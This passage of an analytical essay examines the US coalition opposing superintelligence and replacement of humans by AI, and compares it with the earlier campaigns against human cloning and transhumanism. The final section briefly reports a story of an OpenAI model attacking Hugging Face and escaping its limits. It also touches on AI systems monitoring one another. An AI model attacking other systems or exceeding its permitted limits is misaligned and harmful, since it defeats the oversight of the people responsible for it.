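Another part of the coalition is concerned mainly about children. The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, may spend up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In the launch announcement (Future of Life Institute, 2026), Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide and who brought the country's first lawsuit against an AI chatbot company, said that families, teachers and doctors should care for children. In her case, replacement means a chatbot taking the place of a child's family and friends.

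### What makes humans special?

The coalition agrees that AI should serve people, but its members disagree about why people come first. Many Christian supporters find the reason in Genesis 1:27. A writer in The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, says that human beings alone bear the image of God and that "no machine carries that image". Secular supporters may value people for their consciousness or relationships, or out of loyalty to their own kind.

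These accounts would lead to different conclusions if an AI became conscious. Someone who values consciousness might have to give the machine some moral weight, while someone who believes that only humans bear God's image would not. Both could accept the Declaration's position that the law must not treat AI systems as persons, and that developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood". A Christian may think that no machine could deserve it, while a secular philosopher may think that one could and that this is a good reason not to build it.

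Christians also disagree about what scripture implies for AI policy. *AI and the Cultural Mandate* (RealClearBooks, 2026) quotes writers who reject the transhumanist hope of escaping the human condition by handing decisions to technology, but who think AI tools can revitalise American companies and "restore dominion in the digital age". Wes Moore uses the same idea of dominion to argue for regulation. People who exercise dominion have always used tools, so he needs to explain when a tool starts to control its owner.

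Opposition to changing human nature can also threaten transgender people. Opponents of gender transition sometimes call it a form of transhumanism because it alters the body with technology, so left-wing partners may hear an attack on "altering" humanity as an attack on people they want to protect. The Declaration does not mention gender, but a Humans First organiser praised the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's plan for AI as an example of holding the industry accountable. Spitfire News reports that Blackburn strongly hinted that her Kids Online Safety Act was meant to stop children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read online. At the Humans First town hall in New York, speakers with a background in left-wing organising shared their pronouns, while Allen, who voted for Trump, sat in a back corner.

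### Is advanced AI real?

Many left-wing writers do not believe that superintelligence is coming. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples, including the novelist Cory Doctorow's description of AI as a "spicy autocomplete machine" and similar passages in The Nation and n+1. In this view, a language model only calculates which word is likely to come next, and companies exaggerate its intelligence to attract money. The article names Sanders as an exception. It also argues that predicting words well across millions of cases may require something like knowledge of the world, and that developers now also train models in other ways.

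Someone who thinks AI is just autocomplete can still support rules on jobs, children and liability. But the same person might see the ban on superintelligence as free advertising for AI companies, since a ban implies that their boasts are credible. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's statement shows some of this doubt. It rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and says the technology does not replace the knowledge and hands-on work many jobs need. Safety advocates argue almost the opposite, that AI will soon do those jobs better than people.

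### Suspicions about who is in charge

Skepticism about the threat can extend to the people who warn of it. An organiser told Spitfire News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First, which later became independent. The reporter mentioned critics' claim that such groups serve as a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies, which the groups dispute.

Critics on the right suspect the opposite. In the Daily Wire, a conservative website, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* accuses Humans First of posing as conservative while relying on a left-wing network. It cites one organiser who came from the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate change, another who had worked to turn out voters for Kamala Harris, and the group's use of software intended for progressive causes. But Humans First describes itself as nonpartisan, and its chair, Amy Kremer, helped to found the Tea Party movement and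 Women for Trump. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims instead that effective altruists founded the group and then disappeared from its website.

The group is linked to the Center for AI Safety, and since it calls itself grassroots, it should publish its early funding. But the link does not show that its supporters are fake. People at the New York meeting included an engineering student worried about entry-level jobs and a therapist whose patients were taking their dilemmas to chatbots.

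### State power and China

The partners also disagree about how much power government should have over AI. Humans First supports Florida's AI Bill of Rights, which would stop children from having accounts with companion chatbots unless a parent agreed. Its opponents fear that companies would have to check everyone's age, perhaps by collecting identity documents. Allen dismissed this objection when Spitfire News put it to him, but nearly everyone at the New York town hall raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them. Left-wing supporters also have to consider that Trump's administration would enforce any federal laws they help to pass, and that Republican governors would oversee enforcement in states such as Florida.

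Partial nationalisation would give the government far more power than age checks would. Bannon and Sanders may both favour it, but their supporters would probably want very different people in charge of the companies. Other Democrats want less drastic measures. California governor Gavin Newsom told Axios that he was "not a 'doomer'" (*Newsom on AI "doomers," Trump and being called "slick"*, 2026), and he prefers regulating AI to halting it.

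China is a problem for a coalition that includes nationalists. None of the Declaration's 33 principles mentions China or a treaty, although a ban that only one country obeyed might move the research elsewhere. Humans in Control does seek an international agreement. Wes Moore avoids the problem by saying the contest is "man versus machine" rather than the United States against China. Trump emphasises the need to compete with China, so partners who support him have to oppose him on this issue. Allen told Spitfire News that his support for Trump had nothing to do with AI policy.

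### What the coalition has achieved

The coalition's members share credit for defeating one proposal in Congress, before they had a common platform. In the summer of 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Hawley, who opposed the ban, told his conservative audience that "we killed it on the Senate floor". The Statement on Superintelligence came several months later, so it cannot have influenced the result. The episode shows that politicians could cooperate against a specific proposal without agreeing on what humanity is for. Trump later tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order.

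The coalition has had both its clearest success and a clear failure in Florida. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Both projects concern children and families. The state senate passed the AI Bill of Rights, but the speaker of the Florida House, Daniel Perez, refused to hold a vote on it. Kremer led a group to his office to demand one.

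By 1 October 2026, governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had issued executive orders or taken other steps on AI within a month. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, was forming a bipartisan group of governors with Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana. *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026), an Associated Press report, links the states' activity to public concern and to warnings from technology executives. The pro-human campaign may have added to that concern, but nobody has shown that it caused any of the orders.

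Congress had left Washington for the midterm elections without passing a law in response. Sanders had held a briefing and Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI, but Sloan found little agreement on legislation. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and relied on a voluntary accord with technology companies. In November his AI task force discussed how to encourage companies to report attacks by AI agents, but the administration had not announced compulsory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

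Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Wes Moore credits an "AI earthquake" with helping them win, and wants them to treat oversight as an emergency in their first 100 hours. If voters come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, Republican partners could find it harder to keep supporting it. Protecting children may be the easiest issue for the parties to cooperate on, since Josh Hawley's Senate office announced a bipartisan bill on children and AI chatbots in October 2025. Democrats could vote for that bill without accepting his views on transhumanism.

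## What did earlier campaigns against cloning and transhumanism achieve?

Between 1997 and 2005, opponents of human cloning won bans in many countries and several American states. But Congress never passed a ban, and the United Nations produced only a non-binding declaration. Opponents of transhumanism won much less. Both groups quoted enthusiasts for redesigning humanity as a warning, much as AI campaigners now quote Page and Sutton. Their critics called them bioconservatives, meaning people who oppose, on religious, moral or political grounds, using technology to alter human nature, although some were left-wing environmentalists or feminists.

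### Whom the campaigners quoted

The argument over human cloning began a generation before anyone could clone a mammal. According to the Washington Examiner's *Liberalism and Cloning*, the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg wrote in favour of it in the Washington Post, while James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and Leon Kass, a young doctor and biochemist, wrote against it. Laurence Tribe, a leading liberal constitutional scholar, also opposed it.

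In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Kass, by then a professor at the University of Chicago, testified to a presidential commission in March and published an essay in The New Republic in June. He expanded it the next year as *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998). He used Lederberg as his example of a scientist who saw cloning as a way to perpetuate superior genes and overlooked the moral question.

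Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But in crucial cases, he considered it "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples included incest between consenting adults and eating human flesh. He argued that few people could fully explain their horror at these acts, and that nobody distrusts the horror for that reason. Econlib (2009) points out that this is a general theory of ethics that applies well beyond cloning.

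Kass's theory doesn't show which cases are the crucial ones. Interracial marriage once revolted many people, and Kass himself objected in the early 1970s to in vitro fertilisation, which most people have since accepted. Critics called his principle the "yuck factor", and a Finnish bioethicist was still attacking it more than a decade later, according to BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor*.

Kass also gave reasons that do not depend on disgust. He argued that cloning would be a dangerous experiment on a child, that the child would grow up in the shadow of a genetic original, and that cloning would turn having children into a kind of manufacture. Not all conservatives agreed with him. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in a 1998 book he published with Kass (listed by Contemporary Thinkers), was willing to let married couples clone a child.

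Some of the enthusiasts said they were about to clone a human being. In January 1998 the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would do so, and described cloning as a step towards becoming one with God. In March 2001 a House subcommittee heard from a fertility doctor with similar plans, and from the leader of the Raelians, a sect that believes aliens created humanity. The sect's company, Clonaid, claimed in December 2002 that the first cloned baby had been born, but it never produced any evidence.

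Kass supported the ban on all human cloning that Congress considered in 2001, and submitted his essay *Preventing a Brave New World* with his testimony. In it he wrote that human nature was lying on the operating table while "evangelists are zealously prophesying a post-human future". He did not name any evangelists in that sentence. In *New Republic article advocates a ban on human cloning*, the Foresight Institute, which promotes advanced technology, questioned Kass's assumptions about what a post-human future would mean.

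The environmental writer Bill McKibben named more people in his 2003 book *Enough*. He drew on scientists and futurists such as Watson, the biologist Lee Silver and the biophysicist Gregory Stock to argue that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology would take away what gives human lives meaning. He argued, for example, that a runner with engineered muscles could not know whether a victory was her own. By then Watson had changed sides and favoured improving people by adding genes.

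Silver described a future in which a genetically enriched upper class gradually became a separate species. He expected the market to bring this about whether or not people wanted it, so his scenario was mostly a prediction. Stock subtitled his book on redesigning humans *Our Inevitable Genetic Future*, but he welcomed much of what he foresaw. Campaigners could quote Stock as an advocate but had to be more careful with Silver. AI safety campaigners likewise have to separate Sutton's prediction of succession from his approval of it.

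In a 2002 article, the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi argued for a treaty by warning that enhanced "posthumans" might regard ordinary people as inferior and enslave or slaughter them, or that ordinary people might attack first. They wrote of a "predictable potential for genocide" and compared experiments that alter the species to weapons of mass destruction. Their draft convention would have required governments to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one whose inheritable genes had been altered. It also called for national oversight of fertility clinics and an international body to oversee the treaty.

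### Fukuyama's warning

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known case against a posthuman future in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He argued that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, which he called Factor X. This was a combination of reason, emotion, consciousness and other traits, none of which would be enough alone. He feared that if biotechnology changed that combination in some people, they might claim greater rights than everyone else. He wanted a ban on cloning babies and a new agency that could permit treatments for disease while restricting enhancement.

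Two years later, *Foreign Policy* magazine asked eight thinkers to name the idea that most threatened humanity. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) quoted a press release headed "Cyborg Thinkers to Address Humanity's Future" and mentioned transhumanists' plans to be frozen after death. He admitted that these made the movement look like a cult on the intellectual fringe.

Fukuyama avoided treating the fringe as typical by moving quickly to ordinary medicine. Drugs that change moods, prenatal genetic screening and gene therapy could all be used to enhance people as well as to cure them. He thought society was unlikely to adopt transhumanism suddenly, but might accept one tempting product after another without noticing the moral harm. His argument did not depend on the colourful press release.

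He also argued that human virtues and faults are inseparable. People who felt no jealousy would feel no love, he wrote, and people incapable of violence could not defend themselves, so altering one trait would alter others unpredictably. This is a good reason to test each enhancement carefully, but not to reject them all, because doctors already change people's moods and memories though they can't foresee every consequence.

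### The replies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, answered Fukuyama in his own *Transhumanism* (Bostrom, 2004). He found three assumptions in Fukuyama's case: that humans have a unique essence, that only beings with that essence deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it. Bostrom argued that if the essence is defined narrowly, it is hard to explain why only those who have it deserve equal rights. But if it is defined broadly, perhaps as the capacity to make moral choices, then in his view enhancement would not destroy it, since a healthier and cleverer person could still make such choices.

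Bostrom argued against the wider movement in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity", published in the journal Bioethics in 2005. His opponents tended to combine the fear that becoming posthuman would be degrading in itself with the fear that posthumans would threaten everyone else, and he separated the two.

On the first, he pointed out that cancer, malaria and dementia are natural too, so a trait is not good merely because it is natural. He also objected to campaigners' use of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, arguing that its rulers stunt people's minds to keep them obedient, which is the opposite of enhancement.

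He replied to Annas and his co-authors' warning about the threat to ordinary people that enhancement would probably produce a continuous range of people, not two separate species ready for war. The tallest 90 per cent of people could already join together to enslave the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions prevent it. He concluded that societies could respect the dignity of both humans and posthumans, as they had gradually extended equal status to people they once excluded.

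The height example works only while the strong still need the law and no group is far stronger than the rest. The gap between people and a superintelligence might be much larger than any gap genes could produce. Bostrom's reply is therefore less reassuring about machines replacing humanity than about enhanced people. Bostrom himself later became famous for warning about superintelligence.

The science writer Ronald Bailey replied to Fukuyama in *Transhumanism*, published in Reason with the subtitle "Why striving to be more than human is human". He argued that liberal societies already apply the same laws to brilliant and dull people, so they could also apply the same laws to enhanced and unenhanced people.

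Opponents also complained that the campaigners made a fringe look powerful. They had a point, since in 2004 the World Transhumanist Association had a few thousand members at most, and the Raelians had no known ability to clone anyone. Many scientists feared that Clonaid's publicity would help Congress outlaw medical research unrelated to the Raelians. But Seed and Clonaid had announced their own plans, so lawmakers could take their aims as stated and had only to judge whether they could achieve them. Some of the enthusiasts campaigners quoted, such as Watson and Lederberg, were also among the most distinguished scientists of their time. *Liberalism and Cloning* notes that in 1997 the International Academy of Humanism issued a declaration defending cloning research for its "potential benefits".

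### Why the alliance split over embryos

Almost nobody in American politics defended cloning to produce a child. In 2001 nearly nine in ten Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong. The dispute was over research cloning, in which scientists would make a cloned embryo, take stem cells from it and destroy it within days. They hoped to use the cells to study disease or to grow tissue that a patient's body would not reject.

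Opponents of abortion saw destroying embryos as killing and wanted to ban both kinds of cloning. Patients' groups, the biotechnology industry and most Democrats wanted to outlaw only the birth of a clone. Kass opposed that compromise, telling Congress that once laboratories were producing cloned embryos, "the eugenic revolution will have begun". If such embryos were common, a ban on placing one in a womb would be hard to enforce, since a clinic could do it in private.

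The activist Jeremy Rifkin tried to build an alliance across this divide. In early 2002 he gathered support from dozens of left-wing academics and activists for restrictions on cloning embryos, and he and the conservative editor William Kristol wrote a newspaper article against cloning. Rifkin objected to the biotechnology industry turning human life into a commodity. Judy Norsigian, a women's health campaigner who supported abortion rights, told senators that she wanted a moratorium on research cloning, partly because scientists would need eggs from many women.

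Kass also found an ally outside the religious right in Daniel Callahan, a bioethicist who supported legal abortion. Kass and Callahan (2001) complained that everyone was arguing about federal money for stem cell research while few had noticed the "more momentous" decision about cloning. The two issues proved hard to separate because both involved destroying embryos.

Rifkin's allies were a minority on the left. Tribe, who had opposed cloning in the 1970s, publicly reconsidered in December 1997. He worried that a ban would stigmatise cloned children and encourage the state to police unconventional families. The right was also divided. Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator who opposed abortion, supported research cloning in 2002 because he thought it could save lives and did not regard an embryo outside the womb as equivalent to a child.

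President Bush announced the President's Council on Bioethics in August 2001 and appointed its members, including Kass as chairman and Fukuyama. In July 2002 all 17 members who took a position wanted to ban cloning to produce children. Bush also wanted to ban cloning for research, but the ten members who opposed it, including Fukuyama, could agree only on a four-year moratorium. The other seven would have allowed the research under regulation.

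### What became law

| Date | Body | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | California | Five-year ban on cloning a child | Enacted, and made permanent in 2002 |
| January 1998 | Council of Europe | Protocol against cloning human beings | In force since 2001 in countries that ratified it |
| 11 February 1998 | US Senate | Ban on creating cloned embryos | 42 to 54 on starting debate, which needed 60 |
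| 31 July 2001 | US House | Ban on all human cloning | Passed, 265 to 162; the Senate never voted |
| 27 February 2003 | US House | Ban on all human cloning | Passed, 241 to 155; the Senate never voted |
| 6 November 2003 | UN legal committee | Postpone work on a cloning treaty | Passed, 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions |
| 8 March 2005 | UN General Assembly | Declaration against human cloning | Passed, 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions; not binding |
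| June 2007 | US House | Ban on starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo | Failed, 204 to 213 |

Under the House bills of 2001 and 2003, anyone who cloned a human embryo would have faced up to ten years in prison. In 2001 members first rejected a substitute that would have banned only cloning for pregnancy, by 249 votes to 178. Sixty-three Democrats then voted for the full ban. In the Senate, Sam Brownback and Mary Landrieu proposed a similar bill, while Hatch and the Democrat Dianne Feinstein proposed a version that protected research. Neither side had the 60 votes it needed to end debate, and in June 2002 the party leaders failed to agree on how to hold a vote.

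The split blocked even the measure that nearly everyone claimed to want, most clearly in the 2007 vote. Diana DeGette, a Democrat, introduced a bill that dealt only with cloned pregnancies, and her party's leaders used a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority. Most Republicans voted against it because they thought it would let scientists clone embryos as long as they later destroyed them. Congress has never banned cloning a child.

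The states moved faster. About fifteen passed cloning laws, but they were similarly divided over research. Michigan outlawed both reproductive and research cloning in 1998, while California permitted research cloning in 2002. Abroad, Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001 but licensed research cloning. Canada outlawed both in 2004, the same year France made reproductive cloning a crime against the human species. Several of these governments had already held their own debates about embryos, so American essayists deserve little credit for their laws.

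In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against cloning babies, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States, the Vatican and others insisted on a treaty against all human cloning. After two years of argument, governments settled for a declaration that asked states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it was incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain, China and South Korea voted against the declaration and continued to allow cloning for research. Governments could probably have had a binding treaty on cloned births if the campaigners' allies had accepted a narrower ban.

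The campaigners against enhancement got neither the agency Fukuyama wanted nor the convention that Annas, Andrews and Isasi had drafted. Congress did act on one of the Council's smaller worries in 2006, when both chambers voted unanimously to outlaw the use of tissue from fetuses grown for research. In December 2015, after scientists had developed much cheaper tools for editing genes, Congress also barred the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. The restriction was a clause in a spending bill, so Congress had to renew it each year.

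No one has shown that a cloned baby has been born. The laws may have helped, but the danger to the child, the lack of demand and the technical difficulty would have discouraged most scientists anyway. In 2018, however, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins with edited genes, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the next year. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, the interviewer Joseph Walker counts only three such children. The future Stock called "inevitable" has at least been slow to arrive, though Fukuyama told Walker that he still expects it.

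### Fukuyama on AI

Fukuyama has returned to these questions since AI became powerful, mostly in interviews and podcasts. He told Walker that in the 1990s he had expected biotechnology to matter more than information technology, and that the internet had proved far more disruptive than he imagined. He still thinks biotechnology is the more fundamental threat, because it could change human nature, not just behaviour.

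Fukuyama considers general-purpose AI enormously important but dislikes predicting its effects, which he compares to asking Thomas Edison to foresee every use of electricity. He thinks the main issue is power, and whether people will let machines make life-and-death decisions about others. He suspects they probably will. Yet when Walker asked about a superintelligence that designed a better political system, Fukuyama said nobody would want to give up power to it. Both views can be true if people hand over authority one decision at a time, as Dean Ball fears, without ever agreeing to hand it over altogether.

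Fukuyama, discussing whether machines could deserve rights, rejected the idea that a program is equivalent to a person if nobody can tell their behaviour apart. He thinks inner feeling is crucial and that nobody knows how to detect it. He also criticised technology billionaires, including Thiel, Andreessen and Musk, for moving towards the belief that cleverer people have a right to rule. This is an objection to elite rule, much like Josh Hawley's, and doesn't depend on anyone wanting humanity to disappear.

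Fukuyama published a memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, in 2026. Bailey, who had criticized him in 2004, wrote in a review for Reason, *The rebirth of history and the last man* (2026), that the book tackles transhumanism. On his podcast for Persuasion, an online magazine, Fukuyama has argued that superintelligence is unlikely to cause explosive economic growth because intelligence is only one of the things an economy needs. The writer Richard Hanania, who considers Fukuyama the most important intellectual of the past half-century, disputed his opposition to life extension and genetic engineering in *Cosplaying as the Last Man* (Hanania, 2026).

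Fukuyama also helped to launch Persona, a magazine about technology and human nature. Marusic and Kimbriel's *Persona Launch Party* invited readers to hear him defend the "now very controversial idea of human nature" in Washington on 11 September. On 8 October Persona (2026) published Mark Fisher's "The End of the First Men?", subtitled "A response to Francis Fukuyama".

### How AI differs from cloning

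People could easily picture the victim of a failed cloning experiment. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals died young or had serious defects, so a scientist who tried to clone a person would have been risking a child's health. Superintelligence has not yet harmed anybody, and most people know AI as a useful tool. The closest AI campaigners have come to a similar example is the story of OpenAI's model attacking Hugging Face, which horrified people in focus groups, but that story is about a system escaping its limits rather than humanity being replaced.

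Society also gave up very little by refusing to clone babies. Infertile couples had other ways to have children, and no economy depended on clones. Research cloning did promise benefits to patients, and the campaign for a federal ban on it failed. By 2007 scientists could turn skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, which made research cloning much easier to give up, but this came too late to save the alliance. Superintelligence resembles research cloning much more than cloned babies, since its supporters promise cures and wealth. A pause would therefore meet the kind of opposition that defeated the broad cloning bills, and from a far larger group.

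Countries that gave up cloning lost no power to those that did not, but a government or company that stopped building advanced AI might fear falling behind its rivals.

AI campaigners have one advantage over the opponents of cloning, because fewer organisations could do what they want to ban. Many fertility clinics and animal laboratories could have attempted to clone a person, and a single one working in secret could have broken the ban. Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI, and they depend on a handful of chip suppliers. But most of the laboratories able to attempt human cloning had no wish to do it, so a ban had to stop only a few eccentrics. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop the leading AI companies, which are competing to go further.

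No sizeable business made its money from cloning people, so biotechnology companies could support a ban on cloned births while lobbying to protect research. AI companies have no similarly easy concession to offer, because investors are paying them to build the systems that campaigners want to stop.

Lawmakers could also state the cloning rule in a sentence: do not place a cloned embryo in a womb. It is much harder to say exactly when an AI system becomes too capable. The computer scientist Boaz Barak believes people should keep control of AI and hopes trustworthy systems can monitor the others, but this would require limiting the speed of progress. According to *Being Against Handoverism*, he does not know a good way to set or enforce such a limit.

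Defenders of cloning could appeal to personal freedom, as Tribe did, because the choice would belong to parents. Successionists would find that harder. Ruxandra Teslo has argued that AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding story because, for the first time, the stated goal of a technology is to reduce human agency. She was describing people who want to hand control to an AI, and many developers would say that isn't their goal. But a campaigner who quotes someone who does want this can appeal to voters' wish to run their own lives, without first persuading them that humanity has an essence or that embryos have rights.
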